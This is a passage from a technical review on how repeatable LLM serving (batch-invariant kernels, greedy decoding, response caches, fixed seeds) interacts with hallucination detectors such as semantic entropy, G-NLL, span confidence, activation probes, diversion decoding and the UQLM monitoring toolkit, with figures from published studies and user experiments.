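Few tokens change in this way. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) found that a different batch altered between 0.3% and 1.3% of decoding steps in five open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. But one changed token can change those that follow, because the model continues from what it has written. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that outputs of Llama-3.1-8B often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference most had almost no matching tokens at the same positions. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran GSM8K problems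 through a fine-tuned model of half a billion parameters, both one at a time and in batches of 32. About 0.65% of steps changed, which altered 54% of the answers because they averaged 119 tokens each.

Reasoning models write far more tokens, so their outputs have more chances to diverge. Yuan and colleagues ran greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. On the 2024 AIME problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points, against 1.7 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write long chains of reasoning. The test has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. The variation on these problems disappeared with 32-bit numbers, which have much smaller rounding errors.

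### Keeping the order of additions fixed

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, an open model. It requested 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0, each 1,000 tokens long, and got 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

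The remedy is to make the software **batch-invariant**, so that it adds up the numbers for a request in the same order however many other requests it is processing. Three operations in a language model involve long sums: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention (the step that draws on earlier tokens). For matrix multiplication, the simplest method is to divide the work the same way for every batch size, even where another way would be faster. Attention is harder because its sums grow with the text and have to be split. Ordinary software chooses the number of parts according to how many cores are free, so it might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250. Batch-invariant software fixes the size of the parts instead, so it always splits the 1,000 tokens into three parts of 256 and one of 232.

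With these changes, all 1,000 completions were identical, but the software ran more slowly. Generating 1,000 short outputs with Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention step.

vLLM and SGLang, the two widely used open-source serving programs, have since adopted the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% with two attention programs and roughly 45% to 55% with a third. In sets of 50 trials on Qwen3-8B, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode produced one. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as beta but lists tested models as large as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

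The slowdown can affect requests that don't need repeatable answers. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second on a server handling 11 requests at once. When one of the 11 required a deterministic result, the whole batch had to use the slower software, and the rate fell to 415. Their own system generates text normally, then recomputes it in fixed-size blocks for the requests that need repeatability. If the two versions differ, it goes back to the point where they differ. More than half of the requests needed no correction. Chu and colleagues recompute only the steps where the top two tokens have similar scores. On Llama-3.1-8B, they checked 19% of the steps, and the outputs in their tests were still identical.

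*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* points out that spreading a model over a different number of GPUs still changes the order of additions, even with batch-invariant software. A server can also look deterministic by accident if it is tested only on texts of certain lengths. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching disturbed the logits at more than half of the steps in 256-token texts but at none in 512-token texts, because the standard software happened to use the same order of additions for every batch size at the longer length.

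Hosted services make weaker guarantees of deterministic output. OpenAI introduced its seed setting in 2023 to get "mostly deterministic" outputs, and a user pointed out in a forum post, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, that one of OpenAI's newer interfaces has no such setting. Microsoft warns customers that its own service's answers can vary even when the seed and the reported system configuration are the same.

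### Why the leftover variation is a poor warning sign

If greedy answers vary anyway, a user might hope to detect guesses by asking at temperature 0 several times. The trouble is that rounding can only change the output where two tokens are almost tied. In Chu and colleagues' tests, the replacement token was one of the model's top two candidates in 94% to 99% of cases for four of the five models. (The fifth, a reasoning model, had a wider spread.)

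Many near-ties concern wording rather than facts. Yuan and colleagues show the probabilities at a point where two runs diverged. In one run "know" had 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, and in the other "have" led by 0.01 percentage points. The two answers for Feynman's birthplace are another case. Both are right because Queens is part of New York City, but a strict two-way entailment test would still put them in separate groups.

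A real guess can also go unnoticed at temperature 0. The top two years in question A have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.30, so their logits differ by 0.29. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty recorded this gap at each token that batching changed. In float16, which is more precise than bfloat16, batching changed 62 tokens in 32,640 steps for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the gap was below 0.05 every time. In bfloat16, the fine-tuned version had a median gap of 0.125 at the changed tokens, with 95% of gaps no more than 0.25 and a maximum of 0.5. At temperature 0, question A would therefore nearly always get the answer 1911, although two ordinary samples differ 70% of the time.

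Even when the top two tokens are nearly tied, a change in batch size usually leaves the greedy choice the same. In the float16 test, only 4.4% of the steps with a gap below 0.05 changed when the batch grew from 1 to 32. If a model were split almost evenly between two years as its answer, two samples at temperature 1 would differ about half of the time, so sampling would be more than ten times as likely as the change in batch size to reveal the uncertainty.

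Repeating the request also helps less than it does with sampling, because the rounding errors aren't drawn at random each time. In the same study, batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave exactly the same statistics, apparently because the software added the numbers in the same order for all three. Ten requests to a quiet server may all use the same order of additions.

The variation could be more informative in long chains of reasoning, where a harmless change of wording early on can alter the reasoning that follows. Such changes probably lead to different answers more often when the model is unsure. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gave models a graduate economics exam, treats inconsistency at temperature 0 as a sign that a model hasn't committed to an answer, though it notes that the setting has no effect on OpenAI's reasoning models, which still sample. But a user who can raise the temperature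 has no reason to measure disagreement through an effect that depends on other people's traffic.

### Answers from a cache

With a response cache, the model doesn't run again when a prompt is repeated. Dai, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Independence Aware Caching for LLM Workflows*, describe the common design, used in the programming framework LangChain, which stores one response per prompt. If the first person to ask question A gets 1909, which has a probability of 0.20, everyone who asks afterwards gets 1909 too. A detector that requests ten samples through the cache receives ten copies of that answer and computes a semantic entropy of 0, whatever the temperature.

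A cache can also return different samples for the same prompt. Dai and colleagues store a list of independent samples for each prompt and let the programmer choose how to read it. In "repeatable" mode, every call starts at the top of the list. In "independent" mode, each call takes the next unused sample, and the program generates a new one with the model when the list runs out. If the list for question A begins 1909, 1911, 1912, 1911, three repeatable calls return 1909 each time, while three independent calls return 1909, 1911 and 1912.

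They added this cache to SpecFix, a tool that repairs ambiguous descriptions of programming problems and uses semantic entropy to find the ambiguity. A first run on 100 problems with GPT-4.1 mini at temperature 1 cost $1.10. Rerunning it from the cache cost nothing and reproduced every response exactly, including the disagreement between samples. Doubling the number of sampled programs from 20 to 40 cost $0.84 instead of $1.68, because the cache already held half of them.

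Some caches also answer prompts that are only similar to an earlier one. The system in *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) finds a pattern in earlier exchanges, saves it as a small program, and runs that program to answer new prompts of the same form. A cache that treats paraphrases as one question could defeat both resampling and SAC3's rewording test, because it might answer every version from the same stored material.

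With **prompt caching**, unlike answer caching, sampled responses can still disagree, because the model generates a new response each time. OpenAI explains that its version saves the intermediate results of processing the beginning of a prompt, so the model doesn't have to process the same text twice.

### Three kinds of stability

An operator who asks for "consistent" answers may want any of three things, which Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, separate as follows:

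- **Bitwise determinism**: the same request returns exactly the same output, bit for bit.
- **Distributional reproducibility**: individual outputs may differ, but each possible answer keeps the same frequency from day to day and from one machine to another.
- **Semantic stability**: the wording may differ, but the meaning or the result of the task stays the same.

Using disagreement as a warning sign depends on the second. If 1911 makes up 40% of the samples on Monday, it should make up about 40% on Friday, or a threshold set on Monday will no longer work. The third can make guessing harder to detect. A user wants a stable meaning on question B, but a system that answers question A with 1911 every time, in different words, is also semantically stable, and nobody could tell from its answers that the model was guessing.

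Ordinary servers come close to the second goal for short answers, because rounding affects sampling much less than it affects greedy decoding. Suppose a change of batch raises the logit for 1911 by 0.125, which is more than most of the shifts Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured in bfloat16. The year's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.43, and the semantic entropy falls from 1.28 to 1.26. The same shift could change which of two nearly tied tokens greedy decoding picks. The small effects add up over long texts, and Yuan and colleagues warn that the variation researchers report between runs mixes the model's uncertainty with numerical noise.

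Deterministic serving removes that noise and can keep the disagreement, as long as the temperature is above 0 and the seed varies. LMSYS describes how SGLang does it. For each token *v* with logit *z*, the software computes a random number *u* between 0 and 1 from the seed, and then picks the token with the highest value of

$$\frac{z_v}{T} + g_v, \qquad g_v = -\ln(-\ln u_v)$$

Adding this term, called Gumbel noise, selects each token with exactly the probability given by the temperature formula. The noise depends on the seed and not on the batch, so the same seed always gives the same answer.

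Suppose an auditor sends question A to such a server ten times, with seeds 1 to 10, and the answers split in proportion to the model's probabilities, giving a semantic entropy of 1.28. A month later, a colleague repeats the test with the same seeds, model and set-up, and gets the same ten answers in the same order. The three goals concern different comparisons here. Each seed gives identical bits in both runs, the answer frequencies match the model's probabilities, and the meaning varies between seeds because the model hasn't learned the year.

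The test fails if the caller doesn't set the seeds. According to SGLang's documentation page *Deterministic Inference*, the deterministic mode uses seed 42 unless a request specifies another. If a monitor written for an ordinary server sent question A ten times at temperature 1 without setting seeds, it would get ten identical answers and record an entropy of 0. The mistake would not be visible in the answers, so the monitor has to set a different seed for each request and record it with the result.

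## What a single greedy answer still reveals

Ten identical answers have a semantic entropy of 0, but the model still computed a probability for every token in them. The text shown to the user omits these probabilities. If the server keeps them, they provide an error signal from a single answer, without any sampling.

### Adding up the log-probabilities

Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, propose a score they call G-NLL, the negative log-likelihood of the greedy answer. A program takes the probability of the most likely token at each step and adds up the negative logarithms:

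$$\text{G-NLL} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \max_{v}\, p(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>*t*−1</sub> are the tokens so far, *T* is the length of the answer, and *v* runs over the vocabulary. The score is 0.92 for question A, where the leading year has a probability of 0.40, and 0.03 for B and C. One greedy answer is therefore enough to distinguish the guess from the known fact, but the known fact and the repeated error get the same score. The score has to be computed from the model's probabilities before any temperature is applied, because a temperature of 0.2 would lower the guess's score to 0.24.

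The argument for G-NLL starts from scoring rules, which penalise a forecast according to the outcome. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. If outcomes follow the forecast's own probabilities, the average penalty is the entropy, which is 1.28 for question A. Under the zero-one rule, the penalty is 0 if the most probable outcome occurs and 1 otherwise, so the average penalty is 1 minus the top probability, or 0.60 for question A. G-NLL instead uses the negative logarithm of the top probability, which is easier to compute for long answers and ranks questions in the same order.

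Entropy depends on how probability is spread over the other answers, while G-NLL depends only on the probability of the leading answer. If the leading answer has a probability of 0.5, entropy is higher when the other half is spread over five answers than when it belongs to one, but G-NLL is 0.69 in both cases. If the model is calibrated, its leading answer is wrong half the time either way, so a user who only wants to know whether to trust that answer needs the same score in both cases.

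G-NLL also avoids the noise of a small sample. Aichberger and colleagues simulated models with 20-token vocabularies and four-token answers, small enough to calculate everything exactly. Greedy decoding usually found an answer nearly as probable as the most likely one, whereas entropy estimates varied a lot from one set of samples to the next.

For the real test they used Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Falcon Mamba with 7 billion, each as a base model and after instruction tuning. The questions came from TriviaQA, SVAMP and NQ-Open. G-NLL had an average AUROC of 0.721. The best of five methods that drew ten samples, discrete semantic entropy, had 0.707. The averages over the six models, calculated from the published figures, are:

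| Form of the answer and marking | G-NLL, one greedy answer | Discrete semantic entropy, ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Short phrase, marked by word overlap | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| Short phrase, marked by a model | 0.720 | 0.709 |
| Full sentence, marked by a model | 0.617 | 0.606 |

G-NLL came first in 13 of 18 combinations of model, answer form and marking. It lost two combinations on full sentences from Falcon Mamba and all three for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 70B, which is the most like a commercial assistant of the six models. On full sentences from that Llama model, G-NLL scored 0.562 against 0.600 for discrete semantic entropy. The results support the claim that one greedy answer reveals about as much as ten samples, but give little support to the claim that it reveals more.

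This score works better with greedy decoding than with sampling. When Aichberger and colleagues computed the same sum from one randomly sampled answer to each TriviaQA question, it was significantly worse at detecting errors. Beam search, which follows several candidate texts at once to find a more probable one, did only slightly better than greedy decoding.

G-NLL's main weakness is that it ignores meaning, as Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge, so a known fact with many possible wordings can look more suspect than a guess. Semantic entropy was meant to solve this problem. A version of G-NLL that added up the probabilities of all the wordings would need several samples again.

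When a model reasons at length, the score of its final answer may not reflect a guess it made along the way. Suppose the model settles on 1911 during its reasoning and then repeats that year as its answer. The last token may have a probability of 0.99 and a score of 0.01, because the model made the guess at an earlier token. Adding up the scores for the whole chain would include that token, but also hundreds of harmless choices between words.

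### Looking for the weakest words

Researchers often divide the sum of the tokens' negative log-probabilities by the number of tokens, which can hide a guess in a long sentence. Suppose a 20-token sentence contains a guessed year with a probability of 0.40 and 19 other tokens at 0.99 each. The sentence averages about 0.06 per token, compared with 0.11 for a one-token answer with a probability of 0.90, so the sentence containing the guess looks safer.

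Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, score only the least confident part of an answer. Their program joins the tokens into words and averages the token probabilities within each word to get a confidence *q*. It then averages each pair of neighbouring words and keeps the lowest pair:

$$\text{LSC} = -\log \min_{k} \frac{q_k + q_{k+1}}{2}$$

Suppose the model gives the year in "The theatre opened in 1911" a probability of 0.40 and every other word 0.99. The lowest pair is "in 1911", which has an average probability of 0.695 and gives a score of 0.36, regardless of how long the rest of the text is. The same sentence for question B would score 0.02.

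Averaging over two words keeps a single rare but correct name from being flagged. In tests with artificially lowered probabilities, two adjacent low-probability words raised the score more than three times as much as one. But a guessed date is often a single low-probability word too. Next to a word with a probability of 0.99, even a year with a probability near zero could not raise the score above 0.70.

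Qiao and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, with 2,000 greedy answers per model and set. The average AUROC was 0.80 or 0.79, depending on the marking method. Semantic entropy from six samples did slightly better on Natural Questions for Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, but worse by 0.03 to 0.13 on SQuAD and CoQA.

Answer length may explain part of those wins. A long answer contains more pairs of words, so its lowest-scoring pair tends to score lower. Marking by word overlap or sentence embedding can also wrongly reject long answers. Long answers tend to have lower perplexity. If they were the ones marked wrong, we would expect perplexity to score below 0.5 as a detector, and it did on SQuAD and CoQA for the same two models.

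The score was much weaker on texts that people had labelled. It reached 0.587 on 899 responses in RAGTruth, a collection of answers, summaries and descriptions of data, and 0.596 on 847 open-ended responses in FELM. The FELM figure is low partly because each model calculated probabilities for existing responses that another model had written. A score based on the logits of the whole vocabulary reached 0.649 on FELM, but it requires more than the probabilities of the chosen tokens.

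### Reading the model's activations

A model's activations contain more than the probabilities it finally computes, and training a small classifier on them can replace the ten samples. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, built such classifiers in four steps:

1. The model answers a question with greedy decoding, and a program stores its activations at one layer and one token.
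2. The model answers the same question ten more times at temperature 1, and the program computes the discrete semantic entropy.
3. The program labels each question "high" or "low", with the dividing line where it leaves the least variation within the two groups. Entropies of 0, 0, 0.3, 1.1 and 1.3 would divide between 0.3 and 1.1.
4. A logistic regression learns to predict the label from the activations.

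Once trained, the probe needs only one answer and adds almost no computation. Training requires questions but no answer key, because the labels come from the model's own samples. Kossen and colleagues tested probes on Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Phi-3 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The probes could predict the entropy from activations at the last token of the question, before the model had written any of the answer. An operator could therefore send a question with high predicted entropy to a search engine without generating an answer.

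The probes did better on new kinds of questions than probes trained directly on right and wrong answers, but they didn't perform as well as methods that drew the samples. *SEReDeEP* (2025), a later detector for models that answer from retrieved documents, builds on these probes and reports that they lose about 10% of precision.

A probe trained to predict semantic entropy also misses the errors that semantic entropy misses. Questions B and C have the same entropy, so a perfect probe would give them the same score. Probes trained on correctness can do better on repeated errors, as the cross-model probes did, but they need labelled answers.

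Other detectors read the activations without any training. At each step, the last layer of a model compares its activations with a list of numbers for every token, the token's weight vector, to produce the logits. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, measure how far the activations would have to move before greedy decoding chose a different token *c* instead of its actual choice *ĉ*:

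$$D(c) = \frac{z_{\hat{c}} - z_c}{\lVert w_{\hat{c}} - w_c \rVert}$$

The numerator is the gap between the two logits, and the denominator is the distance between the two weight vectors. The gap between 1911 and 1912 on question A is 0.29, and the gap between the two years on question B is 3.48. If the weight vectors are 2 apart in both cases, the distances are 0.14 and 1.74. The detector adjusts for the size of the activations, averages over a set of likely alternatives and then over all tokens, and treats a small result as a warning.

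The tests covered common-sense questions (CSQA) and two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and AQuA), all with greedy decoding and written-out reasoning. The table gives average AUROCs over the three, calculated from the published figures:

| Detector | Answers needed | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to other tokens | 1 | 0.739 | 0.760 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 1 | 0.672 | 0.705 |
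| *P*(True) | 1 | 0.460 | 0.704 |
| SelfCheckGPT, inference variant | Several | 0.682 | 0.691 |
| Semantic entropy | Several | 0.632 | 0.652 |

The method in the second row ranks answers exactly as G-NLL does. It beat semantic entropy on both models here, which gives some independent support to Aichberger and colleagues.

However, the comparison puts the sampling methods at a disadvantage, because they used only three samples at a temperature of 0.5, and both choices make disagreement a weaker signal. Liu and colleagues attribute the low scores to the many valid ways to reason to the same answer, but they did not test self-consistency, which avoids that problem. They also report that their detectors can lose their advantage on datasets like TriviaQA, where answers are only a few tokens long.

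On the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, the distance measure scored 0.678 for Llama-3.2-3B. Perplexity scored 0.638, and the probability of the whole answer scored 0.513, no better than guessing. Activations may therefore give some warning, though a weak one, of errors like the one on question C. The measure adds little time, taking generation from 31.9 to about 32.7 milliseconds per token.

### Making a greedy decoder look for another answer

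A deterministic procedure can also produce disagreement. In *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models using Diversion Decoding*, Abdeen, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026) have the model answer a question with greedy decoding, then answer it again with the first answer forbidden. Whenever the next token would bring the text too close to the first answer, a program rejects it and takes the next most probable one. The second attempt ends when the model finishes a different answer or the program runs out of candidates. Every step is greedy, so the procedure gives the same result each time.

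When asked for the capital of France, the model kept finding other ways to say Paris, including "(drumroll please)... Par-ee". When asked for the last US state to reintroduce alcohol after Prohibition, it first answered Mississippi, then settled on Utah after two rejections. A model that changes its answer so easily probably had little basis for it.

The program records six measurements of the model's resistance to changing its answer, such as the number of rejected tokens, their log-probabilities, and the lowest probability among the accepted tokens. A classifier trained on 1,300 labelled TriviaQA questions turns these measurements into an error score. On question A, rejecting 1911 leads straight to 1912, which has a probability of 0.30 and so a negative log-probability of 1.20. On question B, the only other year has a negative log-probability of 3.51. The value is the same on question C,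 because the model is as confident in a popular mistake as in a fact.

On 3,600 other TriviaQA questions, diversion decoding had an AUROC of 0.747 for Llama 2 7B and 0.785 for the 13B version, compared with 0.719 and 0.721 for semantic entropy with ten samples. Diversion decoding generated a median of 3.6 times as many tokens as the first answer, while the ten samples used ten times as many.

Some of this lead may come from the classifier's training on labelled questions, which semantic entropy did not have. With 90% of the data for training, the 7B model's score rose to about 0.82, while the 13B model's stayed near 0.78. Abdeen and colleagues trained and tested the classifier on the same kind of question and marked answers by word overlap, so it is unclear how well it would work elsewhere. Still, the experiment shows that an operator can recover alternative answers from a model without random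 sampling.

### Asking the model how sure it is

All these scores use numbers that a reader never sees. A model can also state its confidence in words, which remain available under greedy decoding, deterministic serving and even caching. When Del and colleagues tested reasoning models, asking a model once for its confidence predicted errors better than comparing two samples.

Smaller models can be very bad at judging their own answers. In the table above, *P*(True), which asks the model whether its answer is true, did worse than chance for Llama-3.2-3B, scoring 0.39 on AQuA. The distance measure reached 0.76 on the same problems, so the model's activations contained information about its errors that its judgments did not reflect. For Qwen2.5-7B, *P*(True) was about as useful as the probability of the whole answer.

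A percentage describes only the leading answer. A fuller report on question A, such as "probably 1911, but possibly 1912 or 1909", would give a reader most of what ten samples show. Such a report is not guaranteed to match the model's answer distribution, because the model produces it one token at a time, like any other text. Sampling answers separately and comparing their shares with the report would show whether the two match.

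There is evidence that the model contains information about how much its sampled answers would vary. Semantic entropy probes can estimate this spread before the answer begins, and the add-ons that Nakkiran and colleagues trained did much the same for direct answers. Those add-ons mostly failed when the model reasoned in steps, so a report written before the reasoning would probably fail too. Neither result shows that a model can report this information in words.

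On question C, an accurate report would state 97% confidence in the wrong year, so a less accurate one could be more useful. If the training text also contained warnings that the popular date is disputed, the model might express doubt about an answer it nearly always gives. Tan and colleagues' results fit this idea, since *P*(True) detected repeated errors better than the average log-probability did.

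### What operators, customers and readers can see

Anyone running an open model can use every method in this section, and can also raise the temperature and sample. Customers of a hosted model are limited to what its interface returns. According to Qiao and colleagues, most commercial interfaces provide log-probabilities at most, not the activations that probes and distance measures need.

Recent OpenAI models offer less access to log-probabilities. The Responses interface can return them with the text, but OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires requests to leave out log-probabilities, temperature and top-p unless reasoning is turned off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow reasoning to be turned off, so their customers can't compute G-NLL. Customers of GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can, but only for answers generated without reasoning, which may differ from the answers they would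 otherwise use.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepted non-default values of temperature, top-p and top-k in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). Anthropic returns an error if a request to Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 changes any of these settings, so the developer at least learns that the change has no effect. According to OpenRouter, Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the setting, so a developer who asks for temperature 0 may wrongly believe that the answers are greedy.

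When a greedy server shows log-probabilities, a customer can use them to score each answer but can't see whether sampled answers would disagree. With a model that has fixed sampling settings and no log-probabilities, the customer can't score answers this way but can still send the question ten times and compare the answers, as Ding did with Claude Opus 4.7. The customer loses both checks only if the service hides the probabilities and returns the same answer every time.

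| Signal | Operator | Customer of a hosted model | Reader of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between samples | Yes | Yes, if repeated requests produce new samples | No |
| G-NLL and Lowest Span Confidence | Yes | Only with log-probabilities | No |
| Probes and distance measures | Yes | No | No |
| Diversion decoding | Yes | Only with control over single tokens | No |
| Stated confidence | Yes | Yes | Only if the answer includes it |

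The last column describes a reader who has only the finished text, such as a report or a cached reply. That reader can look the fact up or ask another model, but can't get anything more from the first one. If the text gives 1911 as the year the theatre opened and expresses no doubt, the reader can't tell that the model assigned that year a probability of 0.40.

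## Does repeatable serving hide an error signal from users and monitors?

Whether a repeatable system deprives that reader of a warning depends on what the reader would have seen otherwise. The complaint that repeatable answers hide errors rests on four premises:

1. Some wrong answers show up as disagreement between samples.
2. A system that always gives a question the same answer shows no disagreement.
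3. Users or automated monitors would notice the disagreement if the system showed it.
4. Nothing else they can see would warn them as well.

The tests of semantic entropy support the first premise, at least for errors that vary from sample to sample. The second holds by construction for greedy decoding and response caches, though not for deterministic serving with varied seeds. There is much less evidence about the other two, which concern what people and monitoring programs do in practice.

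### What asking again would reveal

Suppose a user asks one of the three invented questions, then opens a new conversation and asks it again. The table shows how often the answers would differ at temperature 1 and under greedy decoding, ignoring rare rounding effects:

| Question | Two sampled answers differ | Three sampled answers are not all the same | Greedy answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (a guess) | 70% | 90% | Never |
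| B (known) | 6% | 9% | Never |
| C (a repeated error) | 6% | 9% | Never |

Now suppose the user asks 100 questions twice each, 50 of them guesses like A and 50 known facts like B. With sampling, about 38 pairs of answers differ, and 35 of those pairs come from guesses. Of the 62 pairs that match, 15 come from guesses. A match therefore lowers the chance that the answer is a guess from 50% to 24%. With greedy decoding, all 100 pairs match and the chance stays at 50%. A user who has learned from sampling systems to trust a repeated answer will then be too trusting. (If ten of the known facts were repeated errors like C, about nine of those errors would be among the matching pairs under sampling too.)

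On question A, a calibrated model's greedy answer is right more often than a sampled one, so greedy decoding is better for people who ask only once. The loss from hiding disagreement between samples therefore depends on how many people ask again.

The calculation assumes a new conversation each time. Within one conversation, the model's first answer is part of the prompt for its second, so the two are not independent draws. A follow-up such as "Are you sure?" also changes the prompt, so even a system that uses greedy decoding may change its answer.

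### Whether people ask twice, and what they conclude

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) made the closest observation of people asking again in a preliminary study for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They watched 16 people use ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) to answer three questions each while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first response was wrong in 13 of the 48 cases, and participants submitted the same wrong answer in nine of those, with an average confidence of 6.15 out of 7.

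In a second round, the researchers suggested follow-up prompts, such as "I think you are wrong. Try again", and had participants repeat the tasks. The final answer stayed the same in 44 of 47 cases and went from wrong to right in the other three. Confidence changed more often than answers did. Participants said they became more confident when ChatGPT repeated an answer several times and less confident when the answer changed. One participant noticed that ChatGPT had dated Tesla's first car to 2008 and later to 2006, asked about the details in three more exchanges, and reached the right answer.

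These participants sensibly took disagreement between answers as a warning. They also took repetition as reassurance, which would be a mistake on a system that repeats every answer. Greedy decoding may therefore give users unfounded reassurance as well as remove a warning. This is a tentative inference from 16 people whom the researchers had encouraged to ask follow-up questions.

Without that encouragement, people may ask less. In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues showed 308 people fixed responses from a fictional assistant and let them write a follow-up question. When a wrong response contained only an answer, 65% wrote one, compared with 28% when it also contained an explanation, as chatbot responses usually do. The follow-up questions were not necessarily repeats of the original, and participants never saw replies to them.

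The same experiment measured the effect of inconsistency within a single response. One explanation stated that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it did not. Users can still see such contradictions under greedy decoding, so the result does not show what repeatable serving hides. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not inserted them deliberately, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

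Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested inconsistency between answers in *One vs. Many*. They asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed each person one, two or three passages from an invented AI assistant. Each passage named either the United Kingdom, which was right, or Germany. The table shows how many people switched from their own answer to the one that all or most of the passages gave. The totals are sums of the published counts, and "all passages" includes people who saw only one.

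| Participant's first answer | Switched when all passages agreed | Switched when two of three agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and the AI's main answer was right | 36 of 38 (95%) | 27 of 38 (71%) |
| Right, and the AI's main answer was wrong | 18 of 19 (95%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Disagreement made people less willing to follow the AI, by about the same amount whether the AI was right or wrong, so it kept some people from accepting a false answer and others from accepting a true one. On balance, this helps on questions like A, where the model's leading answer is usually wrong, but does harm on questions where the samples disagree for harmless reasons.

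Disagreement also lowered people's ratings of the AI's ability by 0.16 standard deviations and raised their scores on questions about the passages by 0.13. Both effects are small. The gain in comprehension was clear with two passages but not with three, perhaps because some readers of three passages sided with the majority. One participant felt confident about Germany because it "came out twice out of the three passages".

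The study's set-up made disagreement much easier to notice than it is in ordinary use. Participants saw the passages together, and Lee and colleagues had edited them to conflict on the main answer. When the researchers asked ChatGPT 20 questions and then repeated, reworded or challenged them, the most common difference between two responses was in phrasing alone. Someone who regenerates an answer therefore has to spot a changed fact among many changed words.

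*From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of students' ChatGPT logs, notes that students often catch wrong or contradictory answers and respond with frustration or an attempt to repair the conversation. But noticing a contradiction is different from asking a question twice to look for one, and nobody appears to have measured how often people do that or how much they rely on it. Greedy decoding plausibly takes a useful warning away from a careful minority, but nobody has shown that it does so for users in general.

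### What else a user can see

A repeatable answer can still include links to sources, which have an advantage over disagreement between answers. In the Theta experiment, adding sources to responses without explanations reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68% and raised agreement with right ones from 67% to 73%. The disagreement in *One vs. Many* reduced agreement with both.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source link. When Theta was wrong, people who had opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, although the people who chose to look may have been more careful anyway. The researchers had also found the sources mostly accurate, which users cannot count on elsewhere.

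Another option is to reword the question, as SAC3 does automatically. Even a system that uses greedy decoding may then change its answer from 1911 to 1912, unless a cache treats both wordings as the same question.

Users of a repeatable system therefore have other warnings of error, some better than disagreement between samples. But resampling can check an answer without outside material, which matters most for a question like the one about the theatre, where a search may find nothing and the model's own uncertainty may be the only clue.

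### Monitors that draw their own samples

Automated monitors are better suited than human users to checking for disagreement between answers, because a program can routinely repeat every question. Whether repeatable serving affects these monitors depends on where they get their answers.

*UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor of this type, an open-source toolkit from the American healthcare company CVS Health. Given a model and a list of prompts, the toolkit generates an original response to each prompt and several more, five in the paper's example, and scores how well they agree. Its measures include discrete semantic entropy, the rate of exact matches and the probability that the responses do not contradict each other. Confidence scores run from 0 to 1. If the original answer to question A is 1911, about two of the five further answers would match it, giving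 an exact-match score of about 0.4. On question B, the score would usually be 1.

This monitor does not depend on which answer the user received, so an operator can send every user the greedy answer while the monitor samples from the same model at temperature 1.

The monitor does depend on its own settings. If it calls the model at temperature 0, its five further answers will be identical and it will report a confidence of 1 even for a guess. UQLM reaches models through LangChain, so an operator who turns on response caching for a whole application could disable the monitor without noticing, because the only symptom would be high confidence.

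The toolkit can also score existing responses without generating new ones. A monitor using this method might compare the answers that different customers received to the same question. Suppose 1,000 customers ask question A. With sampling, the log would contain 1911 about 400 times, 1912 about 300 times, 1909 about 200 times and 1921 about 100 times. The monitor could compute a semantic entropy of 1.28 from these answers without generating any more. With greedy decoding or a response cache, the log would contain the same year 1,000 times.

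Repeatable serving therefore hides the error signal from a monitor that only compares served answers. It also hides the signal from people who compare their answers, such as two colleagues who would otherwise have found that one got 1911 and the other 1912. It is unclear how many operators look for errors by comparing served answers.

Even then, such a monitor may have other evidence. If the service reveals token probabilities, UQLM can use them to score a single answer. It can also send the question and answer to the same model or another one to judge whether the answer is correct.

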